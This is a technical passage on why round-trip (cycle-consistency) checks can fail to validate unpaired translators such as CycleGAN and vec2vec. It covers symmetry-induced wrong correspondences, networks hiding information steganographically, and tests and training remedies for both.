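A later system avoids part of this problem by training a classifier to recognise bad round trips instead of setting a threshold on the error. In *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one network to turn a picture of unstained tissue into the picture that chemical staining would have produced, and a second network to translate back. They passed each image between the two forms several times and trained the classifier, called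 AQuA, on the resulting series. AQuA separated acceptable from unacceptable images with 99.8% accuracy on about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% on about 2,400 lung images. Pathologists who didn't have the real stained tissue for comparison accepted some of the bad images. The pixel error did not separate good images from bad, even with the real images available.

This result is less general than it sounds because of how the images were labelled. Huang and colleagues labelled an image as bad if it came from a network whose training they had stopped early, and as good if it came from a fully trained one, so AQuA may have learned to recognise the output of poorly trained networks. Encouragingly, it also rejected all the images from an overfitted network, a kind of failure that was not in its training data. But these tests don't measure how often it would catch a single invented detail from an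 otherwise good network, which matters most once a translator is in use.

Any alarm also needs a measured false alarm rate. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the alarm catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't necessarily mistranslated. The medical records were new to vec2vec, but it matched every one correctly when translating from gte to stella.

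Other signals can cover some of the blind spots. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added a measure of how far an input's compressed form lies from those of the training inputs, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. This often improved detection. Bouman and Heskes object that an anomaly can have a perfectly normal compressed form. A translator's user can partly avoid this by measuring the distance in A's own space, before F has had a chance to merge anything:

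√((x − x̄)ᵀ C_xx⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where x̄ and C_xx are the mean and covariance of A's training vectors. This catches the distant vectors that a linear round trip returns perfectly, though not an unusual combination of ordinary values. The user can also train several outward maps on different samples of the data and compare their outputs for the same x. *OOD-RL-Bench* describes the same technique for models that predict how an environment will change, which often disagree most where they had little training data. Maps that share the same bias can still agree on a wrong answer.

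## Perfect round trips with the wrong correspondence

Let W be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, and suppose that F multiplies each vector by W while G multiplies by its transpose. The round trip from A is then

G(F(x)) = WᵀWx = x,

and the trip from B gives WWᵀy = y. Both trips return every vector exactly, because the calculation uses nothing about the data. A researcher could fill in W from a random number generator, without running either network, and the pair would still pass.

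The translation would be useless. Suppose that both networks' vectors have mean zero and that the correct map is some other rotation, Q. The expected squared one-way error is

E‖Wx − Qx‖² = 2E‖x‖² − 2E[(Wx) · (Qx)],

and for a random W the last term averages to zero. The error is therefore about twice the variance, which gives an FVE of about −1, and top-1 retrieval is at chance. W also preserves the distance between every two vectors, so checking that the relations among inputs survive translation doesn't expose the fault either.

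Requiring F's outputs to have the same distribution as B's own vectors rules out most random rotations. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random rotation usually turns the directions in which A's vectors vary most towards ones in which B's vectors hardly vary. Some wrong maps still meet this requirement, and a theorem identifies exactly which ones.

### The symmetry theorem

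Call a pair of translators perfect if F carries A's distribution onto B's, G carries B's onto A's, and both round trips return every vector. These are the pairs for which CycleGAN's adversarial and cycle terms are both at their minimum. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, start from a perfect pair and a distribution-preserving symmetry s, which moves individual vectors in A's space but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. They build a second pair by applying s before translating and undoing it on return:

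F′(x) = F(s(x)) and G′(y) = s⁻¹(G(y)).

This pair is perfect too. Since s(x) has the same distribution as x, F(s(x)) has the same distribution as F(x), which is B's. The same reasoning shows that G′ produces A's distribution. The trip from A gives

G′(F′(x)) = s⁻¹(G(F(s(x)))) = s⁻¹(s(x)) = x,

because G undoes F, and the trip from B gives

F′(G′(y)) = F(s(s⁻¹(G(y)))) = F(G(y)) = y.

But F′ translates x as if it were s(x). If F was correct, F′ is wrong for every vector that s moves.

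Every other perfect pair arises in the same way. Given two perfect pairs, (F, G) and (F′, G′), let s(x) = G(F′(x)), which goes out with one pair and back with the other. F′ carries A's distribution to B's and G carries it back, so s is a symmetry of A. Applying F to both sides gives

F(s(x)) = F(G(F′(x))) = F′(x),

so F′ is F with a symmetry applied first. If the correct translation is itself a perfect pair, then the perfect pairs consist of the correct one and its rearranged versions, one for each symmetry of A. Collecting more unpaired data doesn't help to choose among them, because it only describes more precisely the distributions that they all reproduce.

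The second half of the proof also suggests a test. A user who has trained two pairs of translators from different random starts can translate vectors out with one pair and back with the other. If the vectors end up much further from where they began than either pair's own round-trip error would explain, at least one pair is wrong. If they return to where they began, the two pairs agree, but both may be wrong in the same way.

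Zhu and colleagues introduced the cycle term to reduce the space of possible maps, and it does so by excluding maps that merge inputs. Later papers sometimes overstate its effect. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) describes the term as resolving the ambiguity about which MR image corresponds to which CT scan, but the theorem shows that it doesn't. *CyclOT* (2026), which concerns translators designed to move points as little as possible, also concludes that exact cycle consistency reduces the number of candidates without selecting one. In the linear setting of *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), the outward map can contain any invertible matrix, as long as the return map contains its inverse.

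### When symmetries exist

For separate categories, the symmetries depend on how common each category is. If 40% of inputs are cats, 30% dogs, 20% wolves and 10% foxes, no two categories can be swapped without changing the distribution. If wolves and foxes each make up 15% instead, swapping them is a symmetry, and a pair of translators with perfect round trips could map every wolf to a fox and back.

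Continuous data always have symmetries. In one dimension, let H(x) be the fraction of values below x. The map

s(x) = H⁻¹(1 − H(x))

sends the 10th percentile to the 90th, the 30th to the 70th, and so on. The distribution stays the same, however lopsided it is, but high and low values have changed places.

A neural network would struggle to learn a symmetry that cuts the space into pieces and shuffles them. But Moriakov and colleagues show that smooth symmetries exist whenever the data are a smooth, invertible deformation of a spherical Gaussian. Undoing the deformation, rotating the Gaussian and deforming it again gives a smooth symmetry of the data. Invertible image generators such as Glow produce images by deforming a Gaussian in this way, and their success suggests that the assumption is reasonable for natural images. The assumption allows many symmetries, since specifying a rotation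 in 768 dimensions takes 294,528 numbers.

An identity loss can discourage some of them. Moriakov and colleagues analyse a different version from Zhu and colleagues', one that penalises each map for changing whatever it translates:

α (E‖F(x) − x‖ + E‖G(y) − y‖),

where α is the weight of the penalty. They prove that applying a symmetry s to a pair of translators changes the full loss, L, by a limited amount:

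L(F′, G′) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(F, G) + 2α E‖s(x) − x‖.

C is the largest factor by which s⁻¹ stretches any distance. For a rotation C is 1, so the loss rises by at most 2α times the average distance that s moves a vector. A symmetry that moves vectors only slightly therefore adds little to the loss, even if it reverses a distinction that matters. Because the bound is an upper limit, larger moves don't necessarily raise the loss much either. When A and B look very different, as two kinds of medical scan can, the penalty also raises the loss of the correct translation. Developers then have to keep α small, so even large moves add little to the loss.

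### Digits that changed places

To test whether networks learn such symmetries, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. Both sets of images came from MNIST, so the simplest correct translation was to leave each image unchanged. Using a separate classifier to label the digits before and after translation, they found that the network had instead learned something close to a permutation of the digits, with short cycles in which, for example, 2 became 6 and 6 became 2.

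Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the network may have separated the digit an image shows from its handwriting style. If the digits are about equally common, any of their 10! (about 3.6 million) permutations is roughly a symmetry, and the return map can undo it. A user looking only at the reconstructions would see the right digits.

Their second experiment used BRATS, a collection of brain scans with both T1 and Flair images of each patient. They trained four CycleGANs with different identity-loss weights, then mirrored the translated scans left to right and measured the loss again. Since they had the real scan for each patient, they could also measure the translation's fidelity as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the squared pixel error is lower.

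| Identity-loss weight | Loss | Loss after mirroring | T1 to Flair fidelity (dB) | Fidelity after mirroring (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without an identity loss, mirroring raised the loss by only 22%, even though the fall of 8.4 decibels means the squared pixel error grew about sevenfold. Mirroring would also put a tumour on the wrong side of the brain. With an identity loss, mirroring multiplied the loss by three to five, so the penalty discourages mirroring. Adding the penalty made little difference to the fidelity of the translations.

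The digit network learned a wrong correspondence by itself, but in the scan experiment the researchers did the mirroring. None of the four networks had learned to mirror the scans, so the result shows only that the loss provides little protection against a mirrored translation. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

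### Six descriptions of the same movements

In October 2026, *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* reported a larger test on recorded human movements for which the correct correspondence was known. The researchers took clips from HumanML3D, a dataset that describes each frame of a movement with 263 numbers, and paired each clip with a second description of the same movement. They then trained a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder with slightly noisy codes. Each description had its own input and output stages, but both shared the central part of the network. The network encoded each frame as 64 numbers, and training pushed the codes from both descriptions towards the same standard Gaussian.

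Encoding a movement from one description and decoding it into the other translates it. This would work without further fitting if corresponding codes matched. To test this, the researchers summarised each of 4,384 test clips by the mean and standard deviation of its codes over time, then searched for its counterpart in the other description. They did this with the original codes and again after fitting an alignment on 20,942 matched training clips. The table gives the range over three random starting points for a baseline trained only to reconstruct each description and keep its codes close to Gaussian.

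| Second description | Direct top-1 | Top-1 after Procrustes | Top-1 after CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 6–18% | 96–98% | over 99% |
| The same numbers in a different order | 0.3–37% | 94–99% | over 99% |
| Joint positions | 0.1–0.9% | 59–62% | 96% |
| Joint rotations | 0.2–1.6% | 79–83% | 96% |
| Half the joints, every second frame | 0.2–0.4% | 44–47% | 91–92% |
| Rotations, with positions as the first description | 0.1–0.3% | 19–21% | 56–58% |

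Even two identical descriptions got different codes. With the reordered numbers, direct agreement was 0.3%, 1.5% and 37% in three runs of the same design, so it depended heavily on the random start.

The researchers then added cycle training. The network decoded each code into the other description, encoded the result again, and decoded that new code into the original description. The cycle-consistency loss penalised any difference between the new and original codes, and between the final and original movements. In another version, the researchers omitted the cycle loss and gave the network the matching movements for 64 clips. They compared the versions mainly by translating joint rotations into the full description and measuring how far the joints ended up from their true positions.

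| Training | Direct top-1 | Cosine similarity of corresponding codes | Joint error without translation (mm) | Joint error after translation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2–1.6% | 0.11 to 0.23 | 43–44 | 199–222 |
| Cycle training | 0.1–0.2% | −0.03 to 0.03 | 33 | 434–510 |
| 64 matched clips | 88–90% | 0.82 to 0.83 | 43–44 | 74–80 |

Cycle training raised retrieval after a Procrustes fit from 79–83% for the baseline to 94–95%. The relation between the two sets of codes had become more regular and closer to a rotation. But direct retrieval stayed below 0.2%, and corresponding codes were no more alike than codes for unrelated movements. Translation got much worse, with joints about half a metre from their correct positions.

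The codes still contained most of the information after cycle training. In one run, a linear correction fitted to 200,000 matched frames reduced their error from 497 to 82 millimetres, while the same correction reduced the baseline's error only to 92. The codes were therefore useful to someone with matched pairs but almost unusable without them. The same pattern appeared with a different network design that took neighbouring frames into account, and when the two descriptions had no numbers in common. In the latter case, cycle training raised retrieval after Procrustes alignment to 50–55% but did not improve direct retrieval.

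The 64 matched clips fixed most of the correspondence but not all of the translation. The joint error was still nearly double the error without translation, and a linear correction reduced it by less than 2 millimetres. Some of the remaining gap may come from information that the rotations lack. Missing information can't explain the even larger gap (115–200 millimetres against 43) that appeared when the two descriptions were identical and the network had no matched clips.

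These experiments don't meet the conditions of the symmetry theorem, because the codes' distributions didn't match. The cycle-trained version had no discriminator, and by the study's measure its two sets of codes differed about four times as much as the baseline's. A discriminator might have prevented some of the damage. In a separate version that replaced the cycle loss with a discriminator, direct retrieval rose to between 13% and 44%, though an independent classifier still identified which description a code came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

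### The same losses with the opposite sign

An appendix to the study contains a small construction in which the distributions do match. Networks A and B receive the same input, x, and each coordinate of x is a standard Gaussian number. With noise of size 0.1, A's encoder produces

z = ax + 0.1ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and a = √0.99, which gives the code a variance of exactly 1. A's decoder divides the code by a. Now let B do the same with the sign reversed, so that its encoder produces −ax + 0.1ε and its decoder divides by −a. Each network works well by itself, and both sets of codes follow the same standard Gaussian.

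A translation from A to B passes A's code to B's decoder, which returns −z/a, or roughly −x. The correct answer is x, since both networks describe the same input. On the way back, B's encoder reverses the sign again and produces z + 0.1ε′, where ε′ is new noise. A's decoder turns this into x plus a little noise. The losses per coordinate are the same as they would be if B used the correct sign.

| | B with the same sign | B with the opposite sign |
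|---|---|---|
| Error when each network reconstructs its own input | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cycle loss on the codes | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cycle loss on the inputs | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| One-way squared error | 0.010 | 4.01 |

With the sign reversed, the round trip has an FVE of 0.98 and the translation has an FVE of about −3. A discriminator can't detect the reversal, because −x has the same distribution as x. A researcher who saw only the losses would have no reason to prefer the correct network.

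The construction works equally well if, instead of reversing every sign, each network reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of any subset of them. According to the study, a real network with shared parameters may be unable to produce every such arrangement, so the construction shows only that the losses allow these solutions, not that training will reach them.

### Adding a third network

It might seem that a longer loop would expose the error, just as passing a sentence through two foreign languages gives a mistranslation more chances to show. In the construction it never does. Write P_i for the matrix that reorders and flips the coordinates for network i. Ignoring the noise, the map from network i to network j is

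P_jᵀ P_i.

The correct map is the identity, so this is wrong whenever P_i and P_j differ. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives

(P_Aᵀ P_C)(P_Cᵀ P_B)(P_Bᵀ P_A) = P_Aᵀ P_A = I,

because each matrix meets its own transpose and cancels. The same happens in a loop through any number of networks. If only B has its signs reversed, for example, the maps from A to B and from B to C are both wrong, and the two errors cancel.

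Maps have this form whenever every translation passes through a shared space and each network's map out of that space is the exact inverse of its map in. Kim and colleagues connected their five language models to a shared space in broadly this way. To the extent that the maps in and out are inverses, the loops close by design, and testing them does not show whether a position in the shared space means the same thing for each network.

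Loops are more useful when each map was trained separately, since independent errors usually don't cancel. Suppose each of three maps has a 20% chance of being mirrored, so the chance that at least one is mirrored is 49%. The loop closes if none is mirrored (51%) or if exactly two are (10%). Two maps are mirrored in 16% of the loops that close, so a closed loop lowers the chance of a hidden error from 49% to 16%. This holds only if the errors are independent, and maps trained with the same method on the same kind of data may well share a bias.

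### Whether training avoids the wrong maps

The theorem establishes that wrong solutions exist, but training may not find them. Defenders of unpaired translation can reply that neural networks are biased toward certain maps, and that real data are too uneven to have many usable symmetries. Moriakov and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that something other than the CycleGAN loss keeps permuted digits from appearing more often, and suspect that the network's architecture has a large influence.

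One version of this reply is that the architecture favours small changes. *Continuous Methods* (2022) describes CycleGAN as tending towards minimal transformations, which preserve as much of the input as possible and so make it easier to reconstruct. The experiments by Moriakov and colleagues are consistent with this. Their brain-scan network had skip connections, which pass image detail directly from input to output, and it produced scans the right way round even without an identity loss. The digit network, which had no skip connections, permuted the digits. The comparison is only suggestive, since the data differed too.

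A preference for small changes can also lead to the wrong translation. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on translation between images of ordinary digits and digits rotated by 90 degrees. The correct translation rotates each image, but this moves almost every pixel, and redrawing a digit in place as a different, sideways one is probably easier for these networks. CycleGAN and five similar methods had pixel errors of 0.60 to 0.81 and often changed which digit the image showed. The paper's own method, which was given one matched pair, had an error of 0.20.

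Requiring maps to be smooth rules out symmetries that cut up and shuffle the space, but not rotations or reflections, which are smooth. Preferring simple maps may not be enough either. In a two-dimensional test, Shrestha and colleagues trained a small network with a penalty that favours making each output depend on few inputs. Without a matched pair, the network's outputs covered the right region, but the individual points were in the wrong places, with an error of 0.83. Adding one pair reduced the error to 0.17.

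The argument from uneven geometry is much stronger. Requiring a translator to preserve the distances between vectors as well as their distribution rules out most symmetries. For instance, swapping the high and low percentiles of a lopsided distribution stretches some distances and shrinks others. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that when the distances are the same in both networks, unpaired data determine the correct map if and only if the identity is the only rearrangement that preserves both the distances and the distribution.

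They also prove that almost any data meet this condition. If points are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation is a symmetry. Making the points denser around one spot leaves only the rotations about that spot and the reflections through it. A second, smaller cluster elsewhere leaves a single reflection, and a third cluster off the mirror plane removes that too. On spheres like these, their method recovered a known rotation to within 5 degrees for the uneven data but failed for the evenly spread data and the data with only one cluster.

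This helps to explain why vec2vec and the methods of Dar and Schnaus and colleagues can align text embeddings without pairs, since they all use the relations between vectors. Many embedding models are trained to spread their vectors evenly over a sphere. If that training fully succeeded, every rotation would be a symmetry, but it evidently leaves enough unevenness for these methods to work.

But the theorem assumes that both networks agree about distances, and the usual straight-line distance may not be the one they share. Syrota and colleagues trained image autoencoders that differed in the distribution their codes were meant to follow. Straight-line distances between codes correlated across models at only 0.71 for handwritten digits and 0.61 for pictures of clothing. When they instead measured how much the decoded image changes on the way from one code to the other, the correlation exceeded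 0.97. With these distances, their method reached a top-1 score of 0.87 on the clothing pictures without pairs, while the best competing unpaired method scored 0.07. Even a rotation fitted to the correct pairs scored no higher than 0.07, so restricting the map to rotations would have ruled out any good translation.

Even an approximate symmetry can mislead the method. Photographs of faces look much the same when mirrored, so a map that sends each face to its mirror image nearly preserves both distances and distribution. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Syrota and colleagues' method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the other seven, the map sent faces to their mirror images, and the mirrored face ranked first 87% to 99% of the time, compared with at most 11% for the correct one. The method trains its outward and return maps with a penalty on round-trip error, which doesn't favour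 the correct map over the mirrored one.

Mirror images also cause errors in other settings. The motion dataset contains a mirrored copy of each test clip. In one baseline run on joint rotations, the mirrored copy accounted for only 45 of 4,370 errors in direct retrieval, but 48 of the 162 errors that remained after a CCA fit. *Déjà Vu* (2026) uses round trips to choose between candidate matches for a part of an object in two photographs. The check improved results overall, mostly by rejecting spurious matches, but it replaced 2,213 correct matches with wrong ones. Nearly two thirds of these wrong matches were to another labelled part of the object. When two mirror-symmetric parts have similar representations, a round trip through either one ends close to where it started.

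The defence is therefore strong for text embeddings from similar models, and weaker where distances differ between networks or the data have a near-symmetry. A user without matched pairs can't easily tell which situation applies. They can partly check by applying a suspected symmetry to F's output, undoing it before G, and recomputing the training loss, as Moriakov and colleagues did with the brain scans. If the loss barely changes, it did little to steer training towards the right version. Left-right mirroring is an obvious symmetry to try for images, but it is much harder to know which ones to try for embeddings.

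## Round trips that succeed through hidden signals

A rearranged translation passes both round trips and matches B's distribution only if the data have a symmetry, or something close to one. Translators trained together can also pass without a symmetry if F hides information about the original in its output. Training rewards this most when A contains more detail than B. For example, many aerial photographs share one street map because the map leaves out roof colours and trees. If F omits those details, no G can restore them. The cycle-consistency loss penalises their absence from the reconstructed photograph, so it favours an F that stores them in the map in a form only G can decode.

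To put a figure on the incentive, let y be the correct map for a photograph x. The best that G can do from y, measured by squared error, is to return the average of all photographs with that map, which leaves an error of

E‖x − E[x | y]‖².

F and G can bring the round-trip error to zero by using a private code, which is information in F's output that G can read but that means nothing in B. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) similarly describes the cycle constraint as tending to make the translated image preserve all the information in the input.

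A translated image has enough room to hide a compressed photograph of the same dimensions. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Changing a number by at most one grey level can store one bit, so the whole image can hold about 25 kilobytes.

### Black dots on a white roof

The standard demonstration comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), published the year CycleGAN appeared. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they translated a new photograph into a map and back, the result was nearly identical to the original. It included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other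 datasets. Increasing the generated map's local contrast revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank.

To find out how the map stored the details, they added random noise to it and measured the average change in the returned photograph across 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, brought the change close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine variation, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible streets and blocks.

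Another test showed that G could read F's faint signals precisely. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in two different places, which gave two altered photographs, x′ and x″. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map:

Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x) and Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x).

They then added both changes to the original map. From F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts, although F had not been given a photograph with both trees. G was very sensitive to random noise but handled F's own small changes almost linearly. The code also depended on context. When they added Δ′ to the map of a different scene, G did not reliably produce a tree.

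Finally, Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make G return a photograph of their choice. They succeeded with virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as before, so a map of one town could come back as a photograph of another. The change they needed became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which they interpret as G learning to cooperate.

### What the low error is evidence of

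Suppose A represents an input by two numbers, 2.3 and 7, and B represents only the first. A correct F outputs 2.3. F could also output 2.3007 so that G can recover the 7 from the last digit, which does little harm because the output is still close to 2.3. But F could also output 5.10237. If G ignores the 5.1 and recovers both numbers from the remaining digits, the round trip is perfect even though the translation is wrong, and a classifier built for B would respond to the 5.1.

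When F and G are trained jointly, a low round-trip error shows that F's output identifies the input and that G can decode it, but the parts of the output that B's own tools read may still be wrong.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found something similar in practice when they trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into maps that label every pixel. In one frame it labelled a car as part building and part tree, and G still restored the car. They also found indirect evidence of hidden signals when translating between two actors performing the same movements, where neither side has more detail than the other. That evidence was an unusual sensitivity to noise.

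Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) found more direct evidence in *Augmented CycleGAN*, using nearly 50,000 photographs of shoes and line drawings of them. In one of their models, G received random numbers along with each drawing so it could produce different shoes from the same outline. It did this with real drawings, but when the drawing was one F had made from a photograph, G produced the same shoe whatever the random numbers were.

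### Testing vectors for a private code

Nobody can see that details are missing from a vector, so the tester needs another standard for what counts as hidden. One option is to count information as hidden if B's own tools ignore it. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to real vectors from B and finds the largest amount that leaves B's classifiers, retrieval or later layers working normally. If a round trip fails at that noise level, it depends on something those tools do not use.

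**Adding noise to F(x) before applying G can reveal a hidden signal.** Suppose F stores one of A's coordinates, with variance 1, at a hundredth of its size, and G multiplies it by 100. G then turns noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 into noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the coordinate's FVE falls from 1 to 0. If F stored the coordinate at full size and G didn't rescale it, the same noise would lower the FVE by only 0.0001. It helps to test several noise levels, because without a hidden signal the error should grow in proportion to the noise. When Bashkirova and colleagues tested round trips through the less detailed side, the error rose steeply and then levelled off.

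Noise can weaken a hidden signal without erasing it. By a standard result in information theory, each coordinate can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits, where s and n are the standard deviations of the hidden signal and the noise. With s = 0.01 and n = 0.05, a vector of 768 numbers can still carry about 22 bits, enough in principle to pick out one input among 3 million. Top-1 retrieval can therefore still succeed after noise has destroyed nearly all the hidden detail, so FVE is the better measure here.

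The tester can quantise F(x). Bashkirova and colleagues did this with generated label maps by replacing every pixel with the nearest colour in the official palette, so that the maps could contain only labels. Vectors have no palette, but the tester can round each coordinate to a coarse grid or replace F(x) with the nearest of many cluster centres computed from B's real vectors.

The tester projects F(x) onto the directions B uses, removing everything else, and then applies G. These may be the directions in which B's real vectors vary, or those that affect its later layers. The reverse test is even more informative. The tester gives G only the removed part, with the average vector in place of the rest. If G can still recover much of x, it is using a part of the vector that B does not use.

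One test replaces G with a new return map, G′, fitted to matched pairs of real vectors from B and A. Because G′ has never received F's output, it cannot have learned a private code with F. If G′(F(x)) is about as close to x as G(F(x)) is, F and G probably have no such code. A tester without matched pairs can use the return map from another F and G trained from a different random start, but a poor reconstruction is then harder to interpret because the two sets of maps may have learned different correspondences.

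| Test | No private code | Private code | Innocent reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that B's tools tolerate | Error grows slowly | Error jumps, then levels off | B stores real detail at a small scale |
| Coarse rounding | Most detail returns | Fine detail disappears | B stores real detail at a small scale |
| Only the directions B uses | Little change | Error rises sharply | The tester removed a direction that matters |
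| G′ in place of G | Similar error | Much larger error | F's outputs are less spread out than the vectors used to fit G′ |

The last column matters because fine detail can be legitimate. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a feature with about 5% of the variance determined one of the two outputs. Noise or rounding could damage a feature like that even in a faithful translation. To distinguish legitimate detail from a hidden signal, the tester can train a probe for the detail on B's own vectors and apply it to F(x). If the probe works on both, F has put the detail where B represents it. If G recovers the detail but no probe can find it in B's own vectors, F has probably added something that B doesn't represent.

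A return map computed as the inverse of F can also fail the noise test, because it magnifies whatever F shrinks. A translation with the wrong correspondence but no hidden signal can pass the first three tests, and only a G′ fitted to matched pairs reveals the error.

The Gemma maps of Chen and colleagues would be good candidates for these tests, because the round trip from the small model succeeded even though the translated vectors worked poorly in the large model. Training penalised round-trip error, so the maps may have learned a private code, but they may also just have been inaccurate in ways that affected the large model.

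### Remedies during training

The simplest remedy is to add the noise during training, so that the loss becomes

E‖G(F(x) + n) − x‖₁,

where n is fresh random noise. A faint signal no longer helps G, and F has less reason to produce one. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this along with a second remedy, a "guess" discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and tries to tell which is which. They measured hidden information by how much the reconstruction error rose after they quantised the translation.

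| Training method | Labelling accuracy, game frames | Rise in error, game frames | Labelling accuracy, aerial photographs | Rise in error, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 0.233 | 21.8 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 0.242 | 12.3 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 0.241 | 7.5 |
| UNIT, another unpaired method | 0.075 | 6.4 | 0.212 | 19.6 |

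Both remedies greatly reduced the hidden information, but accuracy improved by only about one percentage point. A model trained on matched pairs reached 0.404 on the game frames and 0.301 on the photographs, so most of CycleGAN's errors there must have other causes. On the game frames, UNIT's error rose less than that of any version of CycleGAN, but its translations were much worse, so a small rise doesn't mean that a pair translates well. It doesn't rule out hidden signals either, because UNIT's reconstructions of those frames were nearly four times as sensitive to noise as those of CycleGAN trained with noise. Training with noise helped more with the two actors, where it cut the squared error of the translation by about a third.

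It isn't obvious why the guess discriminator works, since a perfect reconstruction made from a hidden signal would fool it too. Part of the benefit may come from the lower weight on the cycle-consistency loss, which was between 1 and 2 in these versions and 10 in ordinary CycleGAN. Lowering the weight by itself reduces the reward for hiding information. A difference in weights can't explain the noise results for the aerial photographs and the actors, because those experiments used the same weights as CycleGAN.

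A pair trained with noise may also learn a code that withstands noise, so the tester should check it with a different disturbance. *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation* (Harley, Wei and colleagues, 2019) argues that a well-trained discriminator eventually blocks fine-grained signals, which pushes the hidden information into coarser, more meaningful features. In the paper's experiments with faces, one generated photograph looked identical to a real one, but the network translated the real photograph into a face with a closed mouth and the generated one into a face with its mouth wide open.

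To prevent this, they update each network only when its input is real. On the trip from A, F receives a real x and the error changes only F, while G stays frozen. On the trip from B, the error changes only G. Neither network learns to decode the other's output. They tested this on artificial data in which A contained two independent random numbers and B contained one of them. F had to output B's number and, separately, the number missing from B. This second output had a correlation of 0.695 with the missing number after ordinary training, and 0.998 with the new method.

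The evidence from real images is weaker. CycleGAN and a related method sometimes turned a closed mouth into a smile on the faces, while the new method kept the expression. Harley and colleagues judged this by eye, and they saw no noticeable difference on aerial photographs and maps. They suggest that F can still exploit weaknesses in a frozen G, and the search by Chu and colleagues shows that such weaknesses are easy to find in an ordinary G. The method also can't correct a wrong correspondence that already has zero loss, because neither network then has any error to learn from.

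### Somewhere to put the missing detail

Another approach is to store the details that B cannot represent separately. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, where F could store the missing details openly. Almahairi and colleagues built a similar model, in which an extra network computes a short vector of whatever the drawing leaves out, and G uses both the drawing and the vector. When they added noise to the generated drawings, the reconstructed shoes changed less than before, which suggests that the details had moved into the extra vector. They also measured how closely each model could reproduce the right shoe from a real drawing. Their model's average error was 0.070, compared with 0.079 for the version that only added random numbers and 0.184 for CycleGAN. Giving the model matched pairs for 10% of the data lowered the error to 0.056.

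F can copy the entire input into the extra vector. G can then reconstruct the input without using the translation, so the round trip again fails to test it. Almahairi and colleagues limit this copying by training the vector to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A tester can check for copying by running G on F(x) and the extra vector from a different input. The output should keep the content of x that B can represent and take from the other input only the detail that B cannot represent.

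Guo, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Fork or Fail*, let G return a distribution instead of a single answer. For a photograph and its map, G would be scored on how much probability it gave to the original photograph, so it could spread that probability over many roof colours. The trip from B adds a useful constraint. With z standing for the random choice of details, F must satisfy

F(G(y, z)) = y for every z,

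so F is penalised if roof colours affect its map at all. A very faint signal still costs little unless the model treats even tiny errors as serious.

In a simplified case, Guo and colleagues prove that every local minimum of their objective recovers the correct relation. The proof requires F and G to be linear apart from a constant, the assumed error to shrink to zero, and F's output to have exactly B's distribution. It also assumes that no other linear mixture of B's vector and the missing detail has the same distribution as B's vector. This excludes distributions with linear symmetries, such as a spherical Gaussian, which any rotation leaves unchanged. Guo and colleagues also report results on par with supervised methods for converting between sentences and graphs of facts.

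Sometimes the missing detail has no place in the translation because it belongs to a class that exists in only one of the two collections. *StegoGAN* (2024) deals with such classes and aims to avoid adding realistic but spurious detail to the translation.

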